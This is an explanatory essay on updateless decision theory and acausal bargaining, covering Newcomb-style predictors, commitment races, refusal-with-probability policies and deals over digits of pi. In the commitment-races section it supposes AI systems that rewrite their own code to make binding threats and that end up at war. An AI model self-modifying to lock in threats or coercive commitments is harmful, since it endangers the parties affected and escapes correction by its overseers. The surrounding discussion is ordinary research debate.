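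Demski had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano doubted it. Christiano proposed testing it on an inductor in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth trades to make the agent cross. Demski expected that, if prices jump to 100% for proven statements, this trader would lose everything as soon as the proof appeared, but he agreed that the argument needed checking.

The troll is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, because two agents that both cross can get different outcomes depending on how they decided. But a real trading partner might also care why the other party cooperates. If it rewarded deliberate cooperation and punished accidental cooperation, it would create the same problem for any agent that learns through occasional random trials.

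### Testing whole pictures of the problem

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes a method that needs neither exploration nor a choice of *f*. The agent has finite lists of strategies and "embedders", which are programs that take in a strategy and return a payoff. Each embedder is a hypothesis about how the world responds to the agent. The agent first plugs itself into every embedder and discards those whose expected payoff doesn't match what it actually expects to receive. It then picks the remaining embedder that offers the highest payoff and follows the strategy that earns it.

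In ASP the correct embedder uses the same strategy twice, once in the predictor's calculation and once in the choice of boxes. "Always one-box" then yields $1,000,000. A false embedder might treat the box as full whatever the agent does, and so assign $1,001,000 to two-boxing. An agent that regularly acted on it would find the box empty, and the embedder would fail the comparison with reality. If the agent learns to use the correct embedder, it one-boxes every time.

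The method is optimistic, so its need for a finite list of hypotheses is a serious limit. An agent might instead have an endless list of hypotheses about a button, one for each number of electric shocks the button could give before it starts giving a reward at every press. However many shocks the agent has had, there is still a hypothesis under which the next press brings the reward, so the agent presses forever. The method also optimises each choice separately, and does not naturally handle sequences of choices.

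The original paper on the theory claimed to prove that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. The 2018 write-up gives a simple counterexample in which the agent must make the same move as an opponent, who chooses each move with the same probability as the agent does. The agent would succeed every time if it stuck to either move, but the original version mixes equally good strategies half and half, so the two players match only half the time. A weaker conjecture, restricted to worlds in which the agent never wishes it had been optimising for a different world, remained open. Researchers had set the theory aside because they believed that two such agents would crash in Chicken, where each of two drivers hopes the other will swerve. The write-up shows that this argument rested on confusing two different agents.

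Asymptotic decision theory thus replaces policy selection's unexplained choice of a suitable *f* with another unexplained step, in which someone must put a correct description of the problem on the list. This is easy for a Newcomb problem, but for a trade with an unknown civilisation it would mean specifying in advance how that civilisation responds to every strategy.

### Learning to one-box over many rounds

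Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, objects to giving an agent a ready-made description of its problem. In the discussion of Finnveden's post, Kosoy argues that a realistic agent has to learn everything it knows, including how a predictor behaves, and that learning normally takes many rounds. An ordinary trial-and-error learner that plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly ends up one-boxing, because that gets it the money, and it comes to believe that taking one box causes the million to appear.

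Kosoy distinguishes two kinds of weak predictor. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent can discover that a long enough run of one-boxing leads the predictor to fill the box, and it will one-box. If the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will end up two-boxing. Kosoy doubts that the second case is a fair problem, for much the same reasons as the critics who compared the predictor in ASP to a rock. Demski agrees that an agent should not care about a predictor that is weak enough, but does not agree that this settles every case in between.

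Demski's first objection concerns agents that value the future much less than the present. If the rounds are far enough apart, such an agent prefers $1,000 now to a full box next time. It two-boxes in every round, even though it would rather have been the kind of agent that predictably one-boxes. With the usual sums, this requires extreme impatience. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the agent one-boxed in the previous round. One-boxing costs $1,000 now and brings $1,000,000 in the next round, so the agent two-boxes only if it values money in the next round at less than a thousandth of money today. If money loses half its value to the agent with each year of delay, the rounds would have to be about ten years apart for it to two-box.

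Kosoy accepts the case but concludes that an agent that cares so little about the future should two-box, since that is what it prefers. It would commit itself to one-boxing next time if the predictor could see the commitment. Demski replies that impatience isn't the real cause. If both parties can think before the first round and have each other's source code, the predictor is likely to be right immediately, and an agent that would one-box gets more in the first round, however impatient it is.

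Kosoy argues that if the agent is much more powerful than the predictor, we can't also assume that the predictor is right from the start, because the agent could compute the prediction and do the opposite. Demski replies that the agent could do this but has no reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it. Kosoy then asks how the agent would know that the predictor is right the first time. If the agent learned this from meeting many predictors, it would again have learned that one-boxing brings the money.

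The last round is a harder case for Kosoy's view. An agent that expects no further Newcomb problems has nothing to gain later from one-boxing now, so it two-boxes, and even a weak predictor can predict this. If both sides know which round is the last, the problem extends to earlier rounds. The box will be empty in the last round whatever happens, so one-boxing in the round before it earns no later reward either, and the same argument applies to the round before that. A single exchange between parties who never meet is both a first and a last round, so repeated play helps there only if the parties can learn from similar cases they have reasoned through.

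Kosoy also proposed that an agent could learn, over repeated encounters, to cooperate without running programs that need a lot of computation. The agent considers hypotheses that describe only part of the world, and judges each by the payoff it guarantees. One hypothesis is that the predictor will cooperate if the agent cooperates without running such programs, which guarantees the payoff for mutual cooperation. Another specifies exactly how the predictor responds to each internal state of the agent, but not which state the agent will be in, so it guarantees only the payoff for mutual defection. The agent therefore follows the first hypothesis, and it doesn't need to be given an *f* to do so.

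Kosoy and Alex Appel developed partial hypotheses into a theory called infra-Bayesianism. A hypothesis in this theory is a set of probability distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set. On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said that the theory handles Newcomb's problem and a very large class of similar problems in a fully formal way. Kosoy also explained that an agent cannot predict something that is predicting it, because each prediction would depend on the other. The theory's standard case is therefore a predictor too complex for the agent to model, which is the reverse of ASP.

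### When to trust an earlier self

Policy selection fixes in advance how long the first stage lasts. In the series of posts *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous Diffractor (2024) looks for a rule for which earlier stage an agent should obey. The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)*, begins with an argument for obeying none of them. Suppose two acts each seem to be worth 5, but further thought will show that one is worth 10 and the other nothing. An agent that chooses now gets 5 on average, while one that waits gets 10. More generally, the agent's highest later estimate is at least as high as its later estimate for any particular act. Logical inductors come to expect their later estimates to be right on average, so under certain assumptions they come to prefer thinking longer before they decide.

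The most doubtful assumption is that deciding on an act now is worth no more than the agent's later self will think the act is worth. *UDT1.01* notes that this fails against an opponent that can see early commitments but cannot work out what the agent will do later. The predictor in ASP is such an opponent. Deciding early to one-box is worth $1,000,000, but a later self that has worked out that the box is empty will value one-boxing at nothing.

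*UDT1.01* therefore adds a correction for the special power of early commitments. To judge an act's effects on other possible situations, the agent uses the beliefs of its most recent earlier self that could still bind it and had not yet learned how things would turn out. In ASP, this suggests waiting until the last moment at which the predictor can still follow the decision, which is more informative than an arbitrary *f*. The constraint is also soft, so the agent may break its promise if an act's direct effects prove far more important than the earlier self expected.

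Diffractor had not yet managed to put a logical inductor into this theory. The series was meant to have ten parts, with an algorithm in the eighth, but only five had appeared by December 2025.

*Understanding Trust* approaches the problem by asking whether an agent would want to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues sketch proofs that, under certain assumptions, an updateless agent never strictly prefers to do so. They assume beliefs that an updateless agent can sensibly start from, which they say logical induction does not yet provide.

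They describe the behaviour they want with a variant of counterfactual mugging. Omega tosses a biased coin, asks for $10 on heads, and pays $100 on tails to an agent that would have paid on heads. Beforehand, the agent sees some practice tosses and can estimate the bias. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. So the agent should use information unless the other party's response depends on what the agent would have done without it. A bad starting point would then do less harm, because the agent could keep learning about everything else.

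Extending this to facts that an agent computes is difficult. A policy needs a list of things the agent might learn, and an agent that thinks for longer learns a whole new set of beliefs. At any stage, an inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements. A statement listing all those probabilities would be much longer than any statement in that set, so the inductor assigns no probabilities to the beliefs it might come to hold. In unpublished work that *Understanding Trust* summarises, Eisenstat adds rules for these long statements, so that each change in the inductor's beliefs again looks like ordinary learning from observation. The inductor would still need sensible beliefs about what follows from each policy, and Demski and colleagues only conjecture which further rules would supply them.

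An earlier attempt used universal inductors, which keep a fixed starting point the agent can return to. According to *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors*, they represent uncertainty about which mathematical theory is true, but not about what a computation will output, such as the prediction in ASP.

*Understanding Trust* makes an assumption that is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing what the move is. A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, instead allows an error that shrinks to zero on average as the agent learns. However, the follow-up requires the agent to explore if it has to find the best policy overall.

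## Dividing ten dollars with an opponent who foresees your demand

An agent that predicts its partner perfectly can still get the smaller share of a deal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets its own number in dollars; otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human cannot simulate the agent but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor.

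The human expects the predictor to foresee any number the human writes and choose the best response to it, so the human writes 9. The predictor foresees this and writes 1, because that gets it $1 and any other number would get it nothing. The human receives $9 and the predictor $1, although neither has made a mistake about the other.

The human demands no more than 9 because the predictor needs something to gain by keeping its own demand low. If the human demands 10, the predictor gets nothing whatever it writes, so it has no reason to write 0.

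In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma between unequal parties, cooperation failed because the stronger one defected. Here the two reach a deal, but the stronger party gets the smaller share. Whenever the two numbers add up to exactly 10, neither player can gain by changing only its own number. This is as true of 9 and 1 as of 5 and 5, so the human's foreseeable demand determines the split. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that predictive power can harm an agent in this way. They compare the human to a player who moves first.

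Demanding 9 can be the better choice even if the predictor is sometimes wrong. Suppose the predictor writes 1 when it correctly foresees a 9, and writes 5 when it gets this wrong. A demand for 9 then brings $9 when the prediction is right and nothing when it is wrong, while a demand for 5 always brings $5. Demanding 9 pays better on average if the predictor is right more than 5/9 of the time (about 56%).

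### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

The ten-dollar game resembles Chicken, in which two drivers are on a collision course. The table ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), listing the opponent's ranking first.

| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Opponent drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

An opponent who knows that the predictor will foresee their choice has only two outcomes to compare. If they swerve, the predictor drives straight and they get 2. If they drive straight, the predictor swerves to avoid a crash and they get 4. So the opponent drives straight, just as the human demands $9.

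The political scientist Steven Brams had named this the paradox of omniscience decades earlier. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*, he considers games between an omniscient superior being and an ordinary person. There are 78 structurally different games in which two players have two moves each and rank all four outcomes without ties. In six of them, including Chicken, the person gets their best possible outcome and the superior being gets something worse. In two others, the being also does worse than the person, and its omniscience prevents an outcome that both would prefer.

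The paradox arises only if the person knows that the predictor is omniscient. If the person didn't know, foresight would only help the predictor. The person might cautiously write 4, and the predictor would then write 6.

Brams's solution was to change the rules so that the players start from some outcome and can then move and countermove. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox has no resolution in normal games. Acausal traders couldn't use Brams's solution anyway, because neither can respond to what the other has actually done.

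Predicting an opponent is not always a handicap. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, identify eight games in which good predictions by one player lead to an outcome that is at least second-best for both. They apply one of these games to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which many analysts have treated as Chicken. The United States could blockade Cuba or bomb the Soviet missiles there, and the Soviet Union could withdraw the missiles or keep them. If the crisis were Chicken, the Americans would rather tolerate the missiles than bomb them and risk nuclear war, so the Soviet Union would keep the missiles if it expected the Americans to foresee its choice.

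Brams and Kilgour think the Americans preferred bombing to leaving the missiles in place, and preferred a blockade if the Soviets were going to withdraw. Given these preferences, the Soviet Union could expect its second-best outcome from withdrawing and its worst from keeping the missiles. Foresight helped the Americans because attacking was their best reply to the move they wanted to prevent. The predictor in the ten-dollar game is in a weaker position because its best reply to a greedy demand is to accept $1.

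### The advantage of having fewer options

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in the 1950s why a player might want to have fewer options. Two bargainers usually have a range of deals that both would accept. Wherever they settle in that range, at least one of them would have accepted less, and the other knows it. A bargainer who can no longer back down can therefore get the better deal. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling writes that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A driver in Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, as long as the other driver sees it. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on the ability to make firm commitments.

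In a game of chicken, a driver who commits by throwing away the steering wheel also has to make sure the opponent sees it. The human in Slepnev's game is committed without doing either, because they don't know the predictor's number and so can't adjust to it. The predictor works out the human's number by itself and treats it as settled, so it has to adjust its own number to fit.

### Commitment races

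The predictor could bind itself too. If it chose its policy before simulating the human, it could decide to write 5 whatever the human writes, and a human who knew this would write 5. It could instead decide to write 9, and a human who knew this would write 1. But if both players bind themselves to 9, both get nothing.

Kokotajlo (2019) named this situation in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. The paper uses "consequentialists" for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore how their options came about. They are "bullies", because they make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating. They are also "cowards", because they give in to a credible threat even if the other party created the danger on purpose. Each agent therefore gains by committing before the other does.

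The ten-dollar game shows how tempting it is to commit early. Suppose each side can either commit immediately to demanding $9 or wait and give the best response to the other's move. If both wait, they settle on $5 each.

| | Other side waits | Other side binds itself to 9 |
|---|---|---|
| One side waits | $5, $5 | $1, $9 |
| One side binds itself to 9 | $9, $1 | $0, $0 |

This is Chicken again. Binding oneself earns more than waiting if the other side waits more than one time in five. If both sides have equal opportunity to bind themselves, and each randomises so that the other does equally well with either option, each binds itself 80% of the time. They then collide in 64% of cases and average $1.80 each, whereas they would get $5 each if both waited.

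In such a race, the order of commitments depends on how much each party has learned about the other when it commits, not on clock time. Two civilisations that never meet can therefore still race, and a party can win by committing before it has thought about the other at all. This makes foolish commitments more likely. *The Commitment Races problem* describes a toddler who threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. She couldn't have carried out the threat, but an agent able to keep any commitment might commit at a similarly early stage of its thinking.

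Commitments meant for self-defence can also cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely, using slightly different formulas for what counts as a reasonable demand. When they meet many years later, each regards the other as a bully, and their commitments force them into war.

Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents could make such a mistake, because each party gains by committing earlier, although everyone would benefit if all parties learned more first. Kokotajlo also answers the objection that costly threats are fairly rare among people, arguing that people cannot bind themselves at will, while an AI might only have to change its code, and that fear for its reputation may restrain an AI less.

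One commenter on the post pointed out that a commitment achieves nothing unless the other side learns of it. A driver in Chicken can put on a blindfold, and an opponent who knows this has no reason to throw out the steering wheel. Similarly, the predictor could choose not to simulate the human and write 5. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold is rather like a commitment, because its wearer has to act on prior expectations. It also works only if the opponent knows about it. If the human still thinks the predictor is looking and writes 9, both get nothing.

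### Refusing with a set probability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who devised timeless decision theory, a relative of UDT, doubts that sensible agents would race to commit. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he urged suspicion of any argument that gives $9 to whoever commits first, especially one in which the computationally weaker agent wins. In his view, such races happen only among agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who seems committed.

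Yudkowsky's remedy is to accept unfair demands just rarely enough to make them less profitable than fair ones. If $5 is fair and someone insists on $6, Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demander averages slightly less than $5. If someone demands *d* dollars, where *d* is greater than 5, the probability of accepting has to be just under 5/*d*.

| Demand | Probability of yielding | Demander's average | Refuser's average | Refuser's payoff if it always yielded |
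|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 0.83 | $4.98 | $3.32 | $4 |
| $7 | 0.71 | $4.97 | $2.13 | $3 |
| $8 | 0.62 | $4.96 | $1.24 | $2 |
| $9 | 0.55 | $4.95 | $0.55 | $1 |

In Slepnev's game, a predictor with this policy that foresees a 9 writes 1 with probability 0.55. The rest of the time it writes a higher number, such as 5, and both players get nothing. A human who demands 9 therefore averages $4.95, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. That human does no better against a perfect predictor with this policy than against one that is right only 55% of the time, which is just below the accuracy at which demanding 9 beats an even split.

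Against a human who will write 9 regardless, the policy earns the predictor an average of $0.55, while yielding would earn it $1. The predictor gains only if the policy changes what humans demand.

Kokotajlo agreed with this reasoning but pointed out that Yudkowsky's refuser isn't a consequentialist in the sense of the original argument. It sometimes turns down a dollar it could have had, because of how the offer came about. Kokotajlo remained worried about which agents people will build. Taking the dollar is rational under the standard accounts of rational choice, including causal and evidential decision theory. An AI might be designed to follow one of these accounts, or it might learn to do so early in its development.

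Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. Dai had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and did not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Dai also thought it plausible that capable agents would try to win the races as cleverly as they could, or would mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky agreed that a basic difficulty remained unsolved, and described his answer as an example of how a solution should behave, which he had not derived from first principles.

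### Disagreement about what is fair

The table assumes that both players regard $5 as the fair share. Suppose instead that one player is much poorer and sincerely thinks it should get $6, while the other thinks the split should be even. The poorer player demands $6, and the other accepts 83% of the time. They average $4.98 and $3.32, so the disagreement costs them $1.70 of the $10 between them. If the second player refused every demand above $5, they would lose the whole $10. Refusing only some of the time makes small disagreements much less destructive. Larger ones are still expensive, since the deal fails 38% of the time if one player sincerely believes it deserves $8.

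Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher who works on bargaining between AI systems, doubts that the parties would agree on what is fair. Mutual cooperation is an obvious choice in a symmetric game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, but an asymmetric game can have several divisions that each seem fair by some standard. In a commitment race, the parties also choose their policies before they know each other's. They might agree if all very intelligent agents converged on the same way of making decisions, but DiGiovanni thinks there is a real chance that they won't, because well-informed people still disagree about what it means to win in thought experiments like these.

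DiGiovanni's other objection is that refusal deters only an opponent who responds to incentives. A demander might expect to lose bargaining power if it compromises whenever it foresees a refusal, and so commit to its demand regardless of the other side's policy. The refuser is then assuming, just as the demander is, that the other side will give way once it sees the commitment.

Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, because exploitation means the exploiter gains. Such an agent can still suffer if others carry out commitments that harm both it and themselves. DiGiovanni agreed, and added that an agent that carries out such a commitment need not be stupid, since it expected to benefit when it made the commitment.

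Another participant extended the objection, arguing that a demander could examine the other player's idea of fairness and punish that player more severely the further the idea is from the demander's own. A player who responds to incentives would then adopt the demander's idea. Yudkowsky replied that capable agents would not reward an opponent for being one step more sophisticated than they are. They would refuse, and further sophistication would not help the opponent. The participant accepted that an agent could behave like this but asked why most would. An agent that believes early on that others will simulate it and adapt has good reason to be stubborn, and refusing its demand costs the other player a dollar.

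I would put more weight on the participant's question than on Yudkowsky's reply.

A policy of refusing demands that both sides recognise as unfair can make those demands unprofitable, but two strangers still need a way to agree on which demands are unfair.

### Being predictable before the demand

The human in Slepnev's game writes 9 after hearing only that the other player predicts well. If the human knows nothing about a policy of refusal, the policy can't affect the demand. As in ASP, the stronger party benefits only if the weaker one can foresee what it will do. Yudkowsky's rule is short enough for a human to work out its consequences without a simulation, but the human still needs a reason to believe the predictor follows it.

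The policy can be worthwhile even if most humans don't know about it. Compared with always yielding, the predictor gains $4 from each human who switches from demanding 9 to demanding 5, and loses an average of $0.45 on each who still demands 9. It gains overall if more than about one human in ten switches. If it refused every demand for 9, it would lose $1 on each human who still demanded 9, and more than one in five would have to switch.

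In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit described two people who share an island and can each see what the other is disposed to do. One always carries out threats, and enslaves the other by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave escapes by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening such a person is pointless. Then the enslaver forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up the island over a coconut. The former slave ignores the threat, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it here. Defenders of UDT would dispute that acting on it was irrational, but on either view the policy can't deter someone who doesn't have it in mind when making the threat.

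Kokotajlo has become fairly optimistic but still treats commitment races as a main priority. In later comments, Kokotajlo argues that bullying appeals only to an agent that expects most others to give in. If many of them have defences against exploitation, a bully wastes resources and the others may unite against it. Unlike the consequentialists in the original argument, real agents have probably acquired such defences through evolution, culture or training. Kokotajlo also suspects that no simple decision procedure would handle these situations as well as many people already do.

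One of the defences Kokotajlo suggests is a built-in rule that detects exploitation and refuses it. Greater predictive power can help the stronger party get around this rule, because it can simulate the weaker party in detail and search for an exploitative demand that the rule fails to detect. This is hardly possible when the demand is a single number, but a complicated deal has many more terms in which to hide something unfair. Kokotajlo answers that the rule could treat any demand found through such a search as exploitation. The weaker party would then be vulnerable only if it didn't know that the other side could simulate it.

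Dai is less reassured by the comparison with people, because people often give in to threats and pay ransoms, and an AI that learned from them might do the same. Kokotajlo replied that kidnapping is still rare, because governments suppress it. The analogy to acausal trade is weak, since no government has power over both parties.

DiGiovanni would leave the choice of a bargaining strategy mostly to more capable AI systems, and focus for now on limiting the damage if the parties make incompatible demands. DiGiovanni favours failsafes that are a variant of safe Pareto improvements, changes to how the parties bargain that leave each at least as well off as before. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026.

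Such a failsafe is hard to design because softening a collision can change how much each player gets. Suppose the players in Slepnev's game could arrange to get $3 each whenever their numbers add up to more than 10. The predictor would then refuse a demand for $9, since it would get $3 from a collision and only $1 from yielding. The human could safely demand no more than $6. The predictor would get $4 instead of $1, but the human would get $6 instead of $9 and so would have no reason to agree.

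## A deal over a digit of pi that one side has already computed

In the ten-dollar game, each player hopes to bind itself before it learns the other's demand. Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes two agents that would both have gained by binding themselves before they learned the millionth digit of pi. One is a paperclip maximiser, which cares only about how many paperclips exist, and the other is a staples maximiser, which cares only about staples. Omega computes the digit, and the result determines which agent gets control of the universe and what the universe can produce.

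| | Digit is odd | Digit is even |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in control | Paperclip maximiser | Staples maximiser |
| What the universe can produce | 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples |
| Result if the agent keeps control | 10^10 paperclips | 10^10 staples |
| Result if it hands control over | 10^20 staples | 10^20 paperclips |

The digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser confirms this with its own calculator. The staples maximiser then asks for control, arguing that before they knew the digit, both would have agreed that whoever got control would hand it to the other. At even odds, each agent would have expected 0.5 × 10^10 of its own goods without the deal and 0.5 × 10^20 with it, ten billion times as much. But if the paperclip maximiser honours the deal now, it gives up 10^10 paperclips and gets none in return.

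If Omega had tossed a coin, this would be a form of counterfactual mugging, and an updateless agent would hand over control. But standard UDT acts on whatever it has calculated, as it does in ASP.

Dai found both answers awkward. If the staples maximiser is right, an agent should honour deals it would have made if it had known less, and it is unclear how much less. It might have to honour a deal it would have made without knowing that the first digit of pi is odd, or that 1 + 1 = 2. If the staples maximiser is wrong, perhaps the agents shouldn't have agreed to the exchange even before they knew the digit.

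The deal would have been attractive even at very uneven odds. Before it knows the digit, the paperclip maximiser expects to lose 10^10 paperclips if the digit is odd and gain 10^20 if it is even, so it should agree unless it thinks the probability of "even" is below about one in ten billion. An agent that had roughly calculated the digit to be odd, with a one-in-a-million chance of error, would still have wanted the deal.

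### What the winner's knowledge takes away

One participant in the discussion of Dai's problem compared the agents to the winner and the loser of a lottery. A winner that doesn't know it has won may agree to cooperate, because it might turn out to be the loser. Once it knows, it can only choose between 10^10 and nothing, and the loser has nothing to offer in return. The participant changed their mind more than once, because it seemed natural for an informed winner to keep the prize, but wrong that learning the digit should leave an agent with worse prospects whatever the digit was. Dai agreed that the problem resembled ASP, but thought the right choice was clearer in ASP.

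The deal gets worse for the staples maximiser, the weaker party, if it cannot compute the digit and the paperclip maximiser has known it from the start. If the paperclip maximiser acts on what it knows, it will sign only when the digit is even and it is about to lose control. The staples maximiser then hands over the universe when the digit is even and gets nothing when it is odd. If the staples maximiser refused to sign, it would average 0.5 × 10^10 staples.

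The weaker party therefore needs a reason to believe that the stronger party's policy doesn't depend on the digit. It doesn't need much confidence, because the prize is so large. At even odds, giving is worthwhile beforehand if it adds more than one in ten billion to the probability that the other side would give. But the deal never looked good to an agent that has always known the digit, so it is hard to see what would justify even that much confidence.

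### An AI that writes its own successor

Slepnev argued that an agent should keep such bargains even after it has computed the digit. The argument uses a counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 if the millionth digit of pi is odd, and pays $10,000 if the digit is even and the agent would have paid had it been odd.

1. A good decision theory does whatever it would have bound itself to do in advance.
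2. Binding oneself in advance is like writing the program that will make the choice later.
3. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face Omega, and the AI receives the winnings. The AI cannot compute the digit, but the program will have enough computing power to do so.
4. The AI has only one thing to decide, which is whether the program pays when Omega asks.
5. Writing a program that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is even and loses $100 if it is odd. At even odds the bet is worth $4,950, as it was with a coin.
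6. An AI that is willing to bet on digits of pi will therefore write a program that pays. By step 1, it should also pay if it faces Omega itself, even if it can compute the digit by then.

The AI would do no better with a program that computes the digit before deciding. Omega asks for money only if the digit is odd, so the program already knows the digit when it has to choose. Slepnev allowed that the argument might only show that it is strange to treat logical uncertainty in terms of probabilities.

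*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, which Slepnev posted a few days later, pointed out that the AI would need a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that reflects its builder's ignorance. The uncomfortable consequence is that the AI would have to keep accepting bargains that help copies of itself in logically impossible worlds, even when the relevant fact had become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

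Slepnev's *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) explains the difficulty in terms of computing power. A "stupid" agent that cannot compute the digit should pay, while a "smart" agent that finds the digit obvious should apparently refuse. But a stupid agent that builds a smart one will want it to pay.

Slepnev and Paul Christiano looked for an agent that would pay in this case but still compute the digit when that was useful. Computing is useful, for example, in an ordinary bet that wins $2 if the digit is even and loses $1 if it is odd. Accepting blindly gains $0.50 on average, while computing the digit and accepting only if it is even gains $1 on average.

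1. Take ordinary arithmetic and add the axiom that the digit is even. Separately, take ordinary arithmetic and add the axiom that it is odd. One of these two theories contains a contradiction, but it may take a long proof to find it.
2. Draw random proofs from both theories, with probabilities that depend on the proofs' length. Keep those that show what payoff the agent gets if it runs a given program.
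3. Use these proofs to estimate each program's average payoff, and run the best program.

As in Dai's UDT2, the agent chooses a program instead of a single act, so it can choose one that computes the digit for the ordinary bet and pays in the mugging. Slepnev found that this works given a suitable prior. Someone still has to supply that prior, and the two agents in a trade have different builders.

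### Whose ignorance counts

If neither builder could compute the digit, both would have wanted their agents to honour the paperclip deal. If only the staples maximiser's builder could compute it, that builder had no reason to want this, and the paperclip maximiser can't expect the staples maximiser to have given up control. Judging each agent by what its own builder knew therefore doesn't guarantee a trade, because both builders have to be ignorant of the same fact. A commenter on Dai's post suggested using the first moment at which an agent could have made a general commitment about its future choices, but two agents can also differ in what they know at that moment.

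The way Omega picked the digit also matters. Another commenter argued that the paperclip maximiser should cooperate if Omega chose the digit's position at random. If Omega instead searched for an odd digit so that the paperclip maximiser would win, the gamble was unfair because the staples maximiser never had a chance. A stronger party proposing a deal over a digit could rig it the same way. As a safeguard in counterfactual mugging, Soto suggests that the proposer ask the other side for a random number before explaining the game, then use that number to choose the digit.

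A party that has always known the digit might have a different reason to cooperate. One reader of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out that there may be a vast number of universes in which similar games take place, with the roles reversed in about half of them. If agents that reason alike all hand over control, the paperclip maximiser gains paperclips in the universes where it would have lost. This would work even for an agent that can compute every digit of pi, because the other games really happen. But it changes the problem, an objection that a participant in the earlier discussion had raised to a similar proposal by Slepnev. If the case for cooperating depends on other games, the description of the problem should include them.

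Dai was also thinking of a more practical negotiation, between two people who are building an AI together but want different things from it. They don't yet know how powerful the AI will be or how efficiently it could pursue each person's goals. They could agree now on how to weight their goals, but the weights will probably look wrong later. They could instead have the AI set the weights once it knows more, but by then it may be clear which of them has the stronger bargaining position, as it is once someone has computed the digit.

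### What one would do if the digit were even

A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* doubted that a counterfactual mugging over a digit of pi makes sense. In the commenter's version, Omega asks for $1,000 if the digit is even. If it is odd, Omega pays $1,000,000 to an agent that would have handed over the $1,000 after checking that the digit was even. But if the digit is odd, an agent that checks correctly will find that it is odd, so what the agent would do after correctly finding it even is undefined. One could ask what the agent would do if its calculation malfunctioned, but then it has to doubt its own reasoning. The problem doesn't arise if the agent doesn't check, because Omega can lie to it about the digit.

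Slepnev, building on another reader's suggestion, proposed comparing the lengths of proofs. When the digit is odd, the statements "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both provable, because anything follows from a falsehood. But one may have a short proof that relies only on the agent's program, while the other requires a long calculation to show that the digit is odd. Omega should use the statement with the shorter proof.

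A critic asked why an agent should lose out if the digit's value had a very short proof. Slepnev replied that such a fact would not work as a coin flip, because an agent that could easily work it out in advance would never have agreed to the bargain.

That reply makes the definition depend on how hard the fact is compared with the agent. It works less well for two agents of unequal power. A proof is equally long for both, but the stronger one may find it at once. Omega may therefore be able to use proof length to work out what an agent would do in the impossible case, but not whether that agent was ever uncertain enough to want the bargain.

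Slepnev also conceded that Omega has to reason about an impossible world before it can decide whether to pay, which makes the problem nearly as hard to state as to solve. Dai thought the paperclip deal avoided this difficulty. Nobody has to specify in advance how the staples maximiser would have judged the paperclip maximiser in the even world, because the agents have to work that out as part of the problem.

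### An ignorant self in charge of a knowing one

Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of the logical inductor, describes updatelessness about logical facts as a delegation problem in which a limited agent has to direct a more powerful one. Delegation is easy with coin tosses because, in the usual models, an agent can do all the mathematics from the start. Its earliest self can decide what to do after each possible observation, and its later selves only have to follow that policy.

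When the facts in question are logical, an agent's later selves are cleverer than its earliest self and will prove things that it could not have listed in advance. The earliest self therefore has to choose a complicated program whose reasoning it will not be able to follow, rather than a simple policy. To never disagree with its earlier self, the agent must keep something simple enough for the early self to run in control throughout, with the later self using its greater ability on its behalf.

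A single agent thus contains both a weaker and a stronger party. The weaker one, the early self, has the advantage of moving first because it writes the program. Moving first is enough in Slepnev's mugging, because "pay when asked" is a short instruction with consequences that are easy to see. But most bargains depend on facts that the early self doesn't know will matter. Policy selection lets the early self learn for a while before it decides, but someone still has to choose *f*, which sets how long it learns.

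### Deciding what to ignore

Soto argued in 2024 that this choice is unavoidable. An agent that lets its actions depend on a digit of pi can do better where knowing the digit is useful, but it loses bargains that require it to act the same way whatever the digit is. The same tradeoff applies to every other fact it might learn.

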